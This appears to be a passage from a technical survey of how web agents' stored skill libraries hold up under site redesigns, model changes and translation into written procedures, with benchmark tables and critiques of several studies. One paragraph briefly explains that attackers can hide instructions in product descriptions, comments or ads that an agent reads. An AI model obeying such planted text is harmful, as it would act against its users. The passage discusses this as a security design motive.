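*SkillShift-Bench* is the most direct test of what happens to learned skills when a site changes. Agents learn skills on one version of a site and then use them on another. TimeWarp, a 2026 benchmark by Ishmam and Marino, also tests agents on versions of a site's interface from different periods, but it mainly measures how well agents cope in general.

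The benchmark has 355 tasks on three self-hosted systems:

- GitLab changes from version 12.0.0, released in 2019, to version 16.0.6, released in 2023. The menus and the routes to many pages are different.
- Magento, a system for running online shops, changes from version 1.9.3 to version 2.4.6, which has new menus, tables, product forms and ways of saving.
- WordPress, a system for managing website content, keeps the same database but changes its theme, which determines the layout and the structure of the public pages.

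The developers carried the data over, so a task refers to the same orders, products or posts on both versions. They kept the instructions and success criteria the same, and checked by hand that the new version still had the features each task needs.

Besides the version change, there are two artificial disturbances. The first changes a page's fonts, spacing and button styles, removes or modifies attributes that selectors might use, adds meaningless class names and replaces some simple tags, but leaves the page's functions intact. The second covers the whole page with an overlay during the task. The agent has to dismiss the overlay before any click on the page will work, and it does not come back. Each version appears undisturbed and with each disturbance separately, which gives six conditions. The task can be solved in all of them.

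Four systems learned skills on the undisturbed old version: AWM, which stores written procedures, and ASI, SkillWeaver and WALT, which store code. The backbone models were DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives the average success rates.

| Condition | AWM | ASI | SkillWeaver | WALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 50.1% | 53.7% | 35.1% | 46.8% |
| Old version, altered markup | 43.4% | 48.8% | 28.8% | 43.5% |
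| Old version, pop-up | 22.5% | 24.4% | 15.6% | 25.5% |
| New version | 41.3% | 41.8% | 17.8% | 41.2% |
| New version, altered markup | 37.7% | 33.2% | 13.9% | 32.7% |
| New version, pop-up | 16.9% | 15.8% | 9.7% | 19.1% |

Moving to the new version lowered the success rate by 5.7 percentage points for WALT, 8.8 for AWM, 11.8 for ASI and 17.3 for SkillWeaver, which lost about half its successes. On the old version, altered markup alone lowered the rate by 3 to 7 points, and the pop-up lowered it by 19 to 29. The overall pattern was the same for all three backbone models. The average success rate fell from 46.3% on the old version to 38.7% on the new one with GPT-5 mini, and from 45.1% to 32.0% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

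### How much of the loss comes from broken code

Not all of these losses can be attributed to stored code. AWM stores no code, yet the pop-up lowered its success rate on the old version by 27.6 points, more than it lowered SkillWeaver's or WALT's. The agents also seldom called their stored functions. On the new version with the pop-up, ASI's agent averaged 0.05 calls per task, so it used a stored function in at most one task in twenty. Its success rate was still 26 points lower than without the pop-up, and most of that loss must have come from tasks where the agent used only primitive actions.

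The main comparison did not include an agent without skills, so it cannot show how much harder the altered sites were in themselves. In a separate experiment on Magento, AWM's agent completed 32.5% of tasks on the old version, where it had learned its procedures, and 49.1% on the new one. ASI's success rate on the same site, averaged over three runs, fell from 43.3% to 40.1%. A site update can evidently make tasks easier for an agent while making some of its stored skills outdated.

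The clearest sign of broken functions is the share of calls that failed. For ASI on the old version, this share rose from 9.8% without a disturbance to 24.9% with altered markup and 55.2% with the pop-up. These percentages are rough because ASI made fewer than 0.3 calls per task in these conditions, but the increase is consistent with functions failing to find or click page elements.

SkillWeaver called functions much more often, 1.35 times per task on average. Its success rate halved on the new version, but its functions' recorded failure rate rose only from 0.0% to 2.0%. The functions may have failed without reporting an error, as `update_product_quantity` did, or the agent may have called working functions and then gone wrong elsewhere. With Claude Haiku 4.5, SkillWeaver's agent made almost no calls, so its failures with that model are not evidence about the functions.

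### What the failed runs looked like

The developers examined Magento tasks that ASI's agent, using GPT-5 mini, solved before a change and failed after it.

| Change | Tasks lost | Average steps before | Average steps after | Runs that reached the step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 13 | 5.4 | 6.2 | 6 |
| Altered markup | 10 | 5.9 | 9.7 | 9 |
| Pop-up | 29 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 26 |

When the markup was altered or a pop-up appeared, the agent usually kept trying until it ran out of steps. On the new version of the website, more than half of the failed runs ended before the step limit. For example, one task was to add up the payments for the last five completed orders. On the old version, the agent opened the list of orders and found the correct total in five steps. On the new version, it immediately gave an outdated figure without opening the orders page, which had moved. This kind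 of failure is more dangerous to a user than a run that gets stuck, because it looks like a normal answer.

In another task, the agent had to find the newest pending order. On the undisturbed site, it used one stored function to open the orders and another to filter them by status. With altered markup, the filtering function tried to choose an option from what was now a table header and got an error, and the agent repeated the attempt until it ran out of steps. The developers say the filter had become a header. But the disturbance is supposed to keep every control working, so the filter's old number may instead have passed to a neighbouring header.

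The third example shows how a pop-up can cause more than one kind of failure. The agent had to find reviews containing the word "decent", which normally took three or four steps. The pop-up blocked its click on the link to the reviews, and its attempt to open the page directly also timed out. The agent noticed that something was wrong and asked whether it might proceed, but never dismissed the pop-up. The pop-up had also changed the document, so the agent's number for the search box no longer worked.

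### Learning again or choosing more carefully

Learning the skills again on the redesigned site, the obvious response, did not improve ASI's results. The developers had ASI learn a new library on the new version of Magento, then tested it with each disturbance. The agent completed 35.1% of tasks with altered markup and 14.9% with the pop-up, compared with 36.8% and 16.7% using the old library. These percentages imply about 114 tasks per condition, so each difference is two tasks and may well be due to chance.

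This experiment supports the conclusion that new selectors are little help against an unexpected pop-up. A routine for dismissing pop-ups might help, but only if the agent recognises the pop-up and calls the routine. The experiment does not show that relearning the library is useless after a redesign, because the published comparison omits the new version of the site without disruptions, where a fresh library should be most likely to help.

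*SkillShift-Bench* also introduces MPCR, a method that leaves the library unchanged and adds checks before each action. The backbone model proposes two actions, which can be primitive actions or calls to stored functions. A program checks whether their targets are present, visible, enabled and unobstructed. The model then uses these results to compare the two actions and choose one.

With GPT-5 mini and ASI's library, MPCR raised the average success rate across the six conditions from 37.9% to 41.3%. The largest gain was 6.6 points, on the old version with the pop-up. On the undisturbed new version, the condition closest to an ordinary redesign, the gain was only 0.5 points. MPCR also helped AWM on Magento, where the average rose from 28.1% to 36.1%. AWM stores only text, so MPCR seems to help mainly by improving the choice of actions in general, with protecting code accounting for at most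 part of the benefit.

An ablation on Magento supports the same conclusion. The success rate was 32.7% when the agent took the model's first proposal, 37.0% when the model compared two proposals without the page checks, and 39.2% when the checks were added. The checks did make the agent more selective about its functions, reducing calls from 0.68 to 0.24 per task.

The developers prove a mathematical result for an idealised relative of MPCR. The idealised agent starts from the preferences that its skills suggest, and adjusts them according to what has worked in recent tasks. Let *V<sub>K</sub>* be the total amount by which the site's behaviour changes over *K* tasks. The agent's total shortfall, compared with an agent that always follows the best policy for the current site, then grows no faster than roughly

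*K*<sup>2/3</sup>(*V<sub>K</sub>* + 1)<sup>1/3</sup>

If the total change stays below a fixed amount, this bound on the average shortfall per task is proportional to *K*<sup>−1/3</sup>, so it halves when the agent has done eight times as many tasks. Intuitively, an agent can keep up with a site that changes slowly enough. The proof assumes a limited number of page states, and someone must know *V<sub>K</sub>* in advance to decide how far back the agent should look. The guarantee doesn't apply to MPCR, because MPCR does not learn from earlier tasks.

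### Finding elements by description

A program can also avoid fixed selectors. *SCAFFOLD* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes functions that refer to an element in words, such as "the search input". When a function runs, a small model that can read images and text finds the matching element on the current page. Each function also has a condition that must hold when it finishes. If the condition fails, the system tries once more. It sets aside any function whose recent success rate drops below 60%.

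He and colleagues compared SCAFFOLD with SkillWeaver and with SkillRL, which trains a model together with a skill library. All three were tested on WebArena with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the backbone model. One test added a random delay of up to three seconds before each action. Another shuffled attributes such as class names and internal IDs on every page load. A third repeated the tasks a week later.

| Test | SkillWeaver | SkillRL | SCAFFOLD |
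|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 29.1% | 31.6% | 42.7% |
| Random delays | 25.3% | 28.0% | 40.9% |
| Shuffled attributes | 24.7% | 27.6% | 40.6% |
| One week later | 26.5% | 28.9% | 41.4% |

Shuffling the attributes lowered SCAFFOLD's score by 2.1 points, SkillRL's by 4.0 and SkillWeaver's by 4.4. The random delays lowered their scores by 1.8, 3.6 and 3.8 points, respectively. He and colleagues credit SCAFFOLD's smaller losses to finding elements by description and checking the result of each function.

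That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out others. SCAFFOLD also trains its backbone model on successful runs, which may help the agent recover from more failures. New class names should rarely break SkillWeaver's role-and-label selectors, so at least some of its loss probably has another cause. Scores also fell by 1.3 to 2.7 points in the test one week later, even though WebArena's sites are not redesigned between tests. When Hajimiri and colleagues ran ASI three times on unchanged WebArena sites, the standard deviation of its success rate on a single site was between 0.6 and 3.8 points, depending on the site and model. Differences of two or three points are therefore weak evidence about robustness, though SCAFFOLD had the smallest loss in all three tests.

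Describing elements in words means the model needs extra calls to find them, and it can choose the wrong one without causing an error. Shuffling attributes is a mild form of interface drift because it leaves the labels, layout and page order unchanged.

### Repairing a whole library

When a function fails, an agent can often complete the task without it, but the faulty function stays in the library and may fail again. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) compares such faults to technical debt, the software developers' term for shortcuts and neglected problems that make later work harder. Its system maintains the library between tasks.

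SkillOps stores five things about each skill: what must be true before it runs, what it does, what it produces, how to check the result, and how it is known to fail. It also records which skills depend on one another, which do the same job and which can follow one another. Simple rules use these records and the logs of earlier runs to merge duplicates, repair skills that often fail, retire unneeded ones and add missing checks. If one skill's output does not fit the next skill's input, SkillOps inserts a small conversion step. A maintenance pass over 2,000 skills takes less than a second and makes almost no calls to a language model.

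Song and colleagues tested SkillOps on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. With a library of 200 skills, SkillOps completed 79.5% of tasks, compared with 70.6% for the best alternative, in which a language model ranked the skills and made a plan. SkillOps's score fell to 71.9% without maintenance between tasks and to 15.7% without its own planner, so planning contributed far more than maintenance.

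The effect was smaller when other agents used a library that SkillOps had cleaned up. An agent that combined keyword search with embeddings improved from 38.2% to 41.1%, and a reimplementation of SkillWeaver from 41.3% to 43.8%. The language-model planner gained only 0.5 points, and an agent that received the whole library as text gained nothing.

SkillOps also kept a success rate of about 80% as the library grew to 2,000 skills and the share of deliberately damaged skills rose from 15% to 90%. It led the next-best agent by more than 31 points, but the comparison was uneven because the other agents had to work out each skill's arguments themselves. With 200 skills, this alone lowered the language-model planner's success rate from 70.6% to 51.0%.

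The results support keeping a library free of duplicates and known faults, but none of this tests repair after a website redesign. ALFWorld has no web pages or selectors, and the scoring only compared the agent's planned actions with a reference sequence. On a website, the record of dependencies could be especially useful, because it would show every function that calls a broken login function. Somebody would still have to find the new login button and confirm that the repaired function works.

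### Interfaces that the site maintains

The people who change a website are in the best position to keep the functions that agents use on it working. WebMCP, a 2025 proposal, lets a page offer functions directly to a web agent. Lou and colleagues explain that the site's developers write these functions in JavaScript as part of the page. If the developers move a button or add a step, they can update the function at the same time, and the agent can call it as before. Lou and colleagues include WebMCP in their overview but did not test it.

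*Position* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes that agents write a complete program before they read any page content, an approach it calls compile-and-execute. Asked for the best noise-cancelling headphones under $200, the agent would write a program that searches the shop, filters by price, sorts by rating and adds the first result to the cart. A separate system would then run the program using a fixed set of functions for that site. If the task requires judgement, such as deciding which reviews are negative, the program can call a language model, but that model can't add new actions.

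The proposal's main purpose is security. A web agent normally reads product descriptions, comments and advertisements while deciding what to do next, so an attacker can hide instructions in them. A program written before the agent reads this text can still receive false information from it, but the text can't make the program do something entirely new.

The approach would also remove selectors from the agent's programs if every site had a suitable interface. Assuming this, Piet and colleagues judged that 81% of the WebArena tasks could run as fixed programs with no language model, and that the other 19% needed one only to interpret data. They found no task that required new planning while the program ran. These figures come from people reading the tasks, not from running an agent, and they depend on interfaces that mostly do not exist. The forum's own interface, for example, supports only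 33% of its 129 tasks.

Where a site offers no adequate interface, Piet and colleagues suggest that agent developers build one themselves, either by sending requests directly to the site or by having Playwright operate its pages. With Playwright, the selectors move from the agent's programs into the interface's functions, which someone has to revise whenever the site changes. Such a system would need this maintenance even more than an ordinary web agent does, since no model is monitoring the page to close an unexpected pop-up. Piet and colleagues also want developers to validate these functions before use, because a malicious page could influence a language model that helps to write them. They regard validating functions for many sites, and again after every update, as an unsolved problem.

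## Whether skills made by one model help another

Building a skill library takes many model calls, and developers often switch to a new backbone model. A library is therefore more useful if it still helps after the switch, or if a cheap model can use functions that an expensive one wrote. Zheng and colleagues tested SkillWeaver with several models and found that weaker agents benefit most from its functions. Prabhu and colleagues also tested WALT with several models, but found that stronger models benefit more from its functions.

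| Library | Backbone model | Without functions | With functions | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillWeaver | GPT-4o | 22.6% | 29.8% | 7.2 | 32% |
| SkillWeaver | GPT-4o-mini | 9.2% | 14.1% | 4.9 | 53% |
| WALT | GPT-4.1 | 34.9% | 36.4% | 1.5 | 4% |
| WALT | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% | 55.3% | 2.7 | 5% |
| WALT | GPT-5-mini | 57.5% | 61.5% | 4.0 | 7% |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. GPT-4o-mini had the larger relative gain, but the stronger model gained more percentage points in both papers.

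WALT's trend is also based on little data, because Prabhu and colleagues measured it only on VisualWebArena's classifieds site, which has 234 tasks. The three gains amount to about four, six and nine tasks. GPT-5-mini, which gained the most, was probably using functions it had written itself. Neither the paper nor the released code names the model that wrote the functions, but Lou and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini is the default in WALT's software.

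### The same libraries with five models

Lou and colleagues ran both libraries and Hybrid-Agent's human-made interfaces with five backbone models. The table shows the WebArena success rates without and with the functions.

| Backbone model | SkillWeaver | WALT | Human-made interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.2% → 37.4% | 52.9% → 50.9% | 36.5% → 49.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 32.8% → 30.4% | 44.5% → 46.6% | 26.2% → 42.7% |
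| GPT-5-mini | 26.0% → 27.3% | 46.2% → 46.0% | 19.3% → 38.9% |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 23.6% → 22.9% | 35.3% → 40.2% | 16.6% → 31.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 11.0% → 13.1% | 24.4% → 28.6% | 10.1% → 22.5% |

The results on VisualWebArena were similar. GPT-5 lost 3.5 points with SkillWeaver's functions and 0.9 with WALT's, while GPT-5-nano gained 2.0 points with SkillWeaver's and 7.1 with WALT's. Generated functions thus lowered GPT-5's score and raised GPT-5-nano's in all four comparisons.

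Lou and colleagues conclude that generated functions help consistently only when the model using them is clearly weaker than the model that wrote them. Without skills, GPT-4o completed 22.6% of WebArena tasks in SkillWeaver's framework, and only GPT-5-nano scored clearly lower. In WALT's framework, three models scored below GPT-5-mini, and the functions improved all three models' scores on both benchmarks. Which model is stronger can depend on the framework. Grok 4.1 Fast outscored GPT-5-mini in SkillWeaver's framework but scored slightly lower in WALT's.

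The transfer of skills from a stronger model to a weaker one has been described as one-way "capability distillation". Distillation normally means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. Here, the functions contain the larger model's decisions, such as which menu to open and which fields to fill in, so a weaker model doesn't have to make them itself. A stronger model would mostly have made these decisions correctly anyway, and it also inherits the mistakes of the model that wrote the functions.

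The models that wrote SkillWeaver's library are not known precisely, however. According to Lou and colleagues, GPT-4o produced the trajectories, but o3-mini, a reasoning model, later helped turn them into functions. Comparing each model that uses the library with GPT-4o alone may therefore understate the ability that went into making it.

### How many of the differences could be chance

Most of the changes with generated functions are small. In the audit by Gan and colleagues, written guidance changed the outcome of 34 of 165 tasks. If the same share of outcomes changed in Lou and colleagues' WebArena tasks, and each change was equally likely to help or hurt, the success rate would often move by one or two percentage points by chance, and occasionally by about three.

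By this rough standard, only five of the 20 changes with generated functions stand out. With WALT's functions, GPT-5-nano improved on both benchmarks and Mistral Large 3.1 improved on WebArena. With SkillWeaver's, GPT-5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did worse on VisualWebArena. All five changes fit the proposed rule. Each of the other 15, including both of GPT-5's declines on WebArena, is too small to count as evidence for or against it.

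Results on individual sites also differ widely from the averages. With WALT's functions, GPT-5 gained 4.9 points on the shop's administration pages and lost 7.9 on the forum. GPT-5-nano gained on average with SkillWeaver's functions but fell from 15.5% to 10.7% on the shop. How well a library suits a site seems to matter at least as much as the relative strength of the two models.

### What the human-made interfaces add

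A strong model can evidently make good use of functions that are reliable and cover most of what a site offers. The human-made interfaces raised GPT-5's success rate by 13.4 points, slightly more than GPT-5-nano's 12.4, though GPT-5-mini gained the most at 19.6. These gains suggest that GPT-5 can benefit from stored functions even though it is good at clicking.

Some of this gain reflects a weak starting point. Hybrid-Agent gives the model no screenshots, only long text descriptions of each page that are cut off at a fixed length. With the human-made interfaces, GPT-5 completed 49.9% of tasks, less than the 52.9% it completed in WALT's framework with no stored functions.

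Lou and colleagues also tried adding screenshots to Hybrid-Agent on two sites. With screenshots, the gain from the human-made interfaces shrank from 10.9 points to 6.0 on the shop's administration pages and from 18.8 to 16.0 on the forum. On VisualWebArena, where many tasks depend on images, the interfaces added only 3.4 to 8.2 points.

The comparison shows how good functions can help a strong model, but it doesn't show whether any model could write equally good functions from clicks, because these interfaces bypass the site's pages.

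### Changing the model that writes the functions

Lou and colleagues tested whether a more capable model produces a more useful library by having different models build libraries with the same method. They used only one site for each method because building a library is expensive.

| Method and site | Functions written by | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillWeaver, shop administration | No functions | 43.4% | 25.3% | 9.9% |
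| | GPT-4o | 42.9% | 28.6% | 12.1% |
| | GPT-5-mini | 41.8% | 29.7% | 16.5% |
| | GPT-5 | 44.5% | 31.3% | 17.6% |
| WALT, forum | No functions | 47.4% | 38.6% | 17.5% |
| | GPT-4o | 37.7% | 31.6% | 24.6% |
| | GPT-5-mini | 39.5% | 33.3% | 27.2% |
| | GPT-5 | 48.2% | 43.0% | 29.8% |

On both sites, GPT-5's library was the best one for every model. The choice of library mattered most on the forum, where GPT-5 scored 10.5 points higher with its own functions than with GPT-4o's. GPT-5-nano gained from every library, and gained more from libraries written by stronger models.

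On the forum, GPT-5's function library closed only about 40% of the gap between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5 without functions. On the administration pages, it closed less than a quarter.

The evidence is weaker for the other half of the rule, that a library does not reliably help models as strong as its writer. With its own functions, GPT-5 completed only about two more tasks on the administration pages and about one more on the forum than it did with none. GPT-5-mini's own functions raised its score by 4.4 points on one site and lowered it by 5.3 on the other. On the administration pages, it also gained 3.3 points from functions written by GPT-4o, which is slightly weaker in that framework. No model that used the functions was stronger than GPT-5, so the experiment did not test whether GPT-5's functions would hold back a better model.

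The choice of sites may exaggerate the effects, because Lou and colleagues picked those where the functions had produced the clearest changes in the main experiment.

### A weaker writer that helped stronger models

In *SKILL-DISCO*, Guo, Qi and colleagues (2026) report a result that doesn't fit the one-way rule. GPT-4o wrote a skill library from successful runs on the first half of WebArena's tasks, and six models then used it unchanged on the remaining 406 tasks.

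| Backbone model | Without functions | With GPT-4o's functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 32.5% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 32.5% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 23.9% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.2% | 23.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 10.1% | 18.7% |

Qwen3.5-4B, the weakest model, gained the most, as the rule predicts. But GPT-5-chat, a version of GPT-5 for conversation, gained 4.5 points from functions written by a weaker model, and GPT-4o gained 5.2 points from its own. GPT-4o-mini gained nothing, although it is weaker than the model that wrote the functions. GPT-5-chat's gain is 18 tasks, which is near the limit of what chance could produce with this many tasks, so this counterexample is not decisive.

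How the library is built may explain the difference. SKILL-DISCO rewrites each successful run as a program with loops and conditions, then divides the program into parts that each achieve a subgoal. It groups similar parts from different runs and writes one function for each common pattern. Each function must then pass tests on tasks that were not used to create it. This produced 20 functions for WebArena, compared with 146 from a version of ASI that learned from the same half of the tasks.

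GPT-4o wrote both the ASI and SKILL-DISCO libraries. It completed 24.6% of the test tasks with ASI's functions, only 0.7 percentage points more than with none, while SKILL-DISCO's functions added 5.2 points. SKILL-DISCO's functions also failed less often when called (21.5% of the time, compared with 33.9% for ASI's). The quality of a library therefore depends on more than the strength of the model that wrote it.

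Guo and colleagues saw larger gains on ALFWorld, the text-based household simulation. With GPT-4o's functions, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 54.5% to 98.5%, slightly above the 96.3% that GPT-4o scored without them. ALFWorld has a small set of fixed commands, so a function that works once is likely to keep working. WebArena is the better guide to what a library can do on websites, though Guo and colleagues may have put tasks from the same template in both halves of their split.

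### Separating the library from the framework

A library might also fail to help a new model because the surrounding framework presents it badly. In *WebXSkill*, Wang and colleagues ran the functions from SkillWeaver and WALT in their own framework, which retrieves functions by page address. They report that this raised GPT-5's success rate from 37.4% to 59.7% with SkillWeaver's functions and from 42.9% to 62.3% with WALT's.

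Better use of the functions does not fully explain these gains. In the same framework, GPT-5 also completed 59.7% of the tasks with no stored functions. SkillWeaver's library did not change the total, because gains on the shop, GitLab and the map cancelled out losses on the other two sites. WALT's library added 2.6 points, or four tasks. The 22.3-point gain therefore mainly reflects a change of agent, and probably also a change of tasks.

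The 37.4% seems to come from the longer task list that Lou and colleagues used, not from the *WebXSkill* subset of 154 tasks. The scores for all five sites are identical to theirs, and the two papers share several authors. Judging by the other results, the subset has 44 shop tasks, so an agent could score 27.3% or 29.5% on the shop but not the reported 28.3%. WALT's overall score is 42.9%, but its shop score of 30.9% is also impossible with 44 tasks, and its site scores don't match those of Lou and colleagues. Neither the 37.4% nor the 42.9% is a sound baseline for the redeployed functions.

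Within one framework, GPT-4o's functions did not help GPT-5 even with better retrieval, which agrees with Lou and colleagues' results. Qwen3.5-122B scored 45.5% without functions, 43.5% with SkillWeaver's and 44.2% with WALT's, which are differences of two or three tasks.

By contrast, GPT-5 gained 9.8 points from *WebXSkill*'s library, which Wang and colleagues extracted from GPT-5's own runs. That is 15 tasks, more than chance would usually produce. Qwen3.5-122B gained only 3.2 points from calling the same functions, even though it was the weaker model. GPT-5's gain falls to 6.5 points when the comparison is with an agent that has no library but can take up to three actions per step.

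### Newer models

Few experiments with code skills on websites have used models newer than GPT-5. Guo and colleagues included two small Qwen3.5 models, and Wang and colleagues ran the newer Qwen3.6-35B with their library but did not report its score without one. None of the experiments tested models such as GPT 6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, which lead WebArena-Pro. If Lou and colleagues are right, functions that GPT-4o wrote in 2025 would be of little use to these models.

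Researchers have tested newer models mostly with written procedures, on tasks such as editing spreadsheets and answering questions, so the results may not apply to code skills.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, tested 150 combinations of a model that writes skills, a model that uses them and a type of task. The models came from the GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Qwen3.5 families. The first model wrote instructions based on the second model's own earlier runs. These skills improved performance in 75% of the combinations and lowered it in the rest. *SkillGen* (2026) reports similar results for skills transferred unchanged between models. Of 120 transfers, 70% did no harm and 42% improved performance by more than five points. *SkillGen*'s four benchmarks include Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web tasks, but the published totals combine all four.

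With written procedures, by contrast, stronger models seem to benefit more. On ALFWorld, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 gained from all five writers' skills, while the smallest Gemini model and both Qwen models did worse on average. *Program-Aided Patchable Skill Evolution* (2026) also found that Qwen3.7-Plus, the strongest of three users, generally made the best use of skills. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that a strong model fills in steps that the instructions leave out, while a weak model skips them. A working function contains every step, which may be why GPT-5-nano can benefit from code.

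Studies disagree on whether the strongest model writes the best instructions. In Huang and colleagues' spreadsheet tests, skills written by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, added 5.9 points on average, while those by GPT-5.4 added 1.7. In *SkillGen*'s ALFWorld tests, Qwen-2.5-7B wrote the best skills. But *Program-Aided Patchable Skill Evolution* found that its strongest model's skills transferred best.

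*WikiSkill* (2026) describes how skills written by a weak model can hold back a stronger one. Qwen-3.5-4B's skills for spreadsheet tasks included instructions to use single-line Python commands. This helped the small model avoid errors, but it kept Gemini 3.5 Flash from writing the longer scripts it was capable of. On questions about office documents, however, skills from the same small model lowered its own score from 30.2% to 28.5% but raised Qwen-3.6-27B's from 42.1% to 52.9%.

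Reading a skill is not a reliable way to predict whether it will transfer. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 which of two skills would work better, it was right 46.4% of the time, which is close to chance. When the skills differed by at least five points, it was right only 15.8% of the time. The better skills tended to name specific errors and how to avoid them, while the worse ones gave polished general advice. When told to look for such specifics, GPT-5.4 raised its overall accuracy to 73.8%.

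A developer who changes models may do best to adapt the skill library and retest it. In all 18 transfers between two Qwen models and Claude Opus 4.6 in *EvoMoSkill* (2026), the receiving model scored 2.9 to 50 points higher than it did without skills. But each model scored higher with a library made for it than with any transferred one. Lan and colleagues raised a weak model's pass rate by rewriting skills to suit it, without changing the model itself. The rewritten skills also helped a strong model.

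## Translating code skills into written procedures

A stored function contains both the steps of a task and the details needed to find things on the page. To ship an order from a shop's administration pages, for example, the steps are to open the list of orders, pick the right one and create a shipment. The page details might include the role and label of a button or the part of a table that holds the orders. A redesign may make many of these details wrong while the steps remain correct.

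Translating a code skill into a written procedure keeps the knowledge about the task and drops most of the details about finding page elements. A language model reads the function and writes its steps in plain words. In later tasks, the agent reads these steps and carries them out with primitive actions, looking for each button on the current page. Lou and colleagues tried this with SkillWeaver's functions, which had slightly lowered GPT-5's success rate when the model ran them as code.

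### Earlier uses of written skills

In *Agent Workflow Memory* (AWM), Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) stored routines as text from the start. When a judge approves a run by the system, a language model extracts routines from it. The model is told to extract small routines that recur in many tasks, such as searching for a product, rather than whole errands, such as buying dry cat food and having it delivered. It also replaces details like "dry cat food" with placeholders. Later procedures can build on earlier ones. For example, on a map site, the agent first learned to find a place by its name and then extended this into a procedure for finding its postcode.

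With GPT-4, AWM completed 35.5% of WebArena tasks, compared with 15.0% for an agent that saw pages in the same format but had no procedures. AWM also did better when Wang and colleagues avoided near-identical tasks by using only one from each template (197 in all), scoring 33.2% against 20.5% for the agent without procedures. Later comparisons found much less benefit. AWM gained 3.6 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the ASI experiments, and Li and colleagues measured a loss of half a point with GPT-4.1.

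AWM's procedures still contain some page details. Each step has a description of the page, the reasoning behind the next action, and the action in the format the framework executes. The action can include an element number that will be out of date in the next task.

*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) kept functions as code and added text that helped a language model identify when to use them. It worked on short programs for editing text, answering questions about scenes and drawing pictures. The system finds code that recurs in many solutions and turns each piece into a function. At first these functions had names like `fn_42`, and a language model solved fewer tasks when it received them. The system therefore shows a model examples of each function in use and prompts it to write a readable name and a docstring. For example, `fn_42`, which matches any vowel, became `vowel_regex`. With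 that name in place, the model could identify a later function as one that replaces consonants.

Written instructions have since become a common way to package skills for many kinds of agents, largely through Anthropic's Agent Skills format. A skill is a folder with a required file called SKILL.md, which contains a short description and the instructions. The folder can also hold scripts and reference documents. The agent first sees only the skills' descriptions. It loads the full instructions when it picks a skill, and the other files when it needs them. *Skillware* (Fan and Lan, 2026) lists Codex, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot among the products that can load such folders, and its corpus contains 138,133 distinct SKILL.md files. Because scripts are optional, a skill can be text alone or text with code. Some web systems, such as *WebXSkill* by Wang and colleagues, store both forms.

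### The translator's instructions

Lou and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the translator. Its prompt contained the Python code of one SkillWeaver function and asked for the steps that a person would take to get the same result. The main rules were:

- Describe what the user does and in what order, and leave out selectors and Playwright commands.
- Mention visible things such as search boxes and buttons where this helps, but avoid details of the layout.
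- If the function has a docstring that describes the procedure accurately and completely, reuse it.
- Otherwise, work out the steps from the code alone and add none that the code does not support.

GPT-4.1 returned a brief account of its reasoning and an ordered list of steps. The agent received the resulting text as guidance and could no longer call the function.

Translating a library this way takes one model call per function and no further exploration of the site. However, the prompt contains no screenshot or other information about the website, so GPT-4.1 can compare a docstring with the code below it but can't check whether the code does what its author intended.

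### Shipping an order, in code and in words

Lou and colleagues print one function, `process_order_to_shipped`, next to its translation. The function takes an order number and is for the WebArena shop's administration pages, which run on Magento. The table paraphrases both versions.

| What the function does | Written step |
|---|---|
| Clicks "Sales" in the menu bar, then "Orders", and waits for the page to load | 1. Open the list of orders from the Sales menu. |
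| Finds the table row that contains the order number, clicks "View" in that row, and waits | 2. Find the order by its number and click "View". |
| Clicks "Invoice" and waits | 3. Click "Invoice" to create an invoice with the default settings. |
| Clicks the link "Order #" followed by the number, and waits | 4. Click the "Order #" link to return to the order. |
| Clicks "Ship" and waits | 5. Click "Ship" to create a shipment with the default settings. |

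The selector in the first line of the code matches the name "Sales" preceded by a special character, which the site's font displays as the menu icon, while the written step mentions only the menu. If the shop's owner changed the icon, the function could fail at its first click.

In the second line, the function skips the table's header and searches the rows below for the order number. This works only if the page currently shows that order. Playwright accepts partial matches by default, so a search for order 65 could also match the row for order 165, and the function would then stop with an error. An agent following step 2 can search the list, go to the next page and tell the two orders apart.

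The third and fourth lines translate almost word for word. The fourth line includes the number because the link's label contains it, and the written step has a placeholder in the same position.

The last step has a fault that the translation partly hides. In Magento, "Ship" opens a form for a new shipment, and the shipment is created only when the user presses "Submit Shipment". The printed function ends before that. GPT-4.1 could not see the form, and its written step also omits the second button. But the step does state its purpose, to create a shipment, which gives an agent that sees the unsubmitted form a good reason to submit it. The function would stop at the form without raising an error.

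A list of prerequisites follows the steps. The user must be logged in and on an administration page with the menu visible. The order must exist and be in a state that allows an invoice and a shipment, and no dialog or unsaved form may block the page. The function doesn't check any of these conditions, so GPT-4.1 either inferred them or took them from a docstring that the printed version leaves out. The agent can check them before it starts. The text still contains the word "menubar", a role name from the code.

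### What the text gives up

When following a written procedure, the agent has to find every element itself, and it may pick the wrong one. It also has to judge when a page has loaded, which the function handled by waiting after each page change. The model can follow written steps out of order or stop before the last one, whereas the framework runs a function's lines in order. *Formal Skill* (2026) criticises text-based skills in general for relying on the model to keep the sequence, recover from errors and recognise when it has finished.

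Text also marks the connections between steps less clearly than code does. *Synapse* (2026) explains that the order of the sentences gives the sequence of steps, but a condition in one sentence may apply to an action in another, and the same value may appear under different names. In the shipping example, the condition that the order can still be invoiced is listed with the prerequisites but applies to step 3. In a program, this condition would be an `if` statement around the click.

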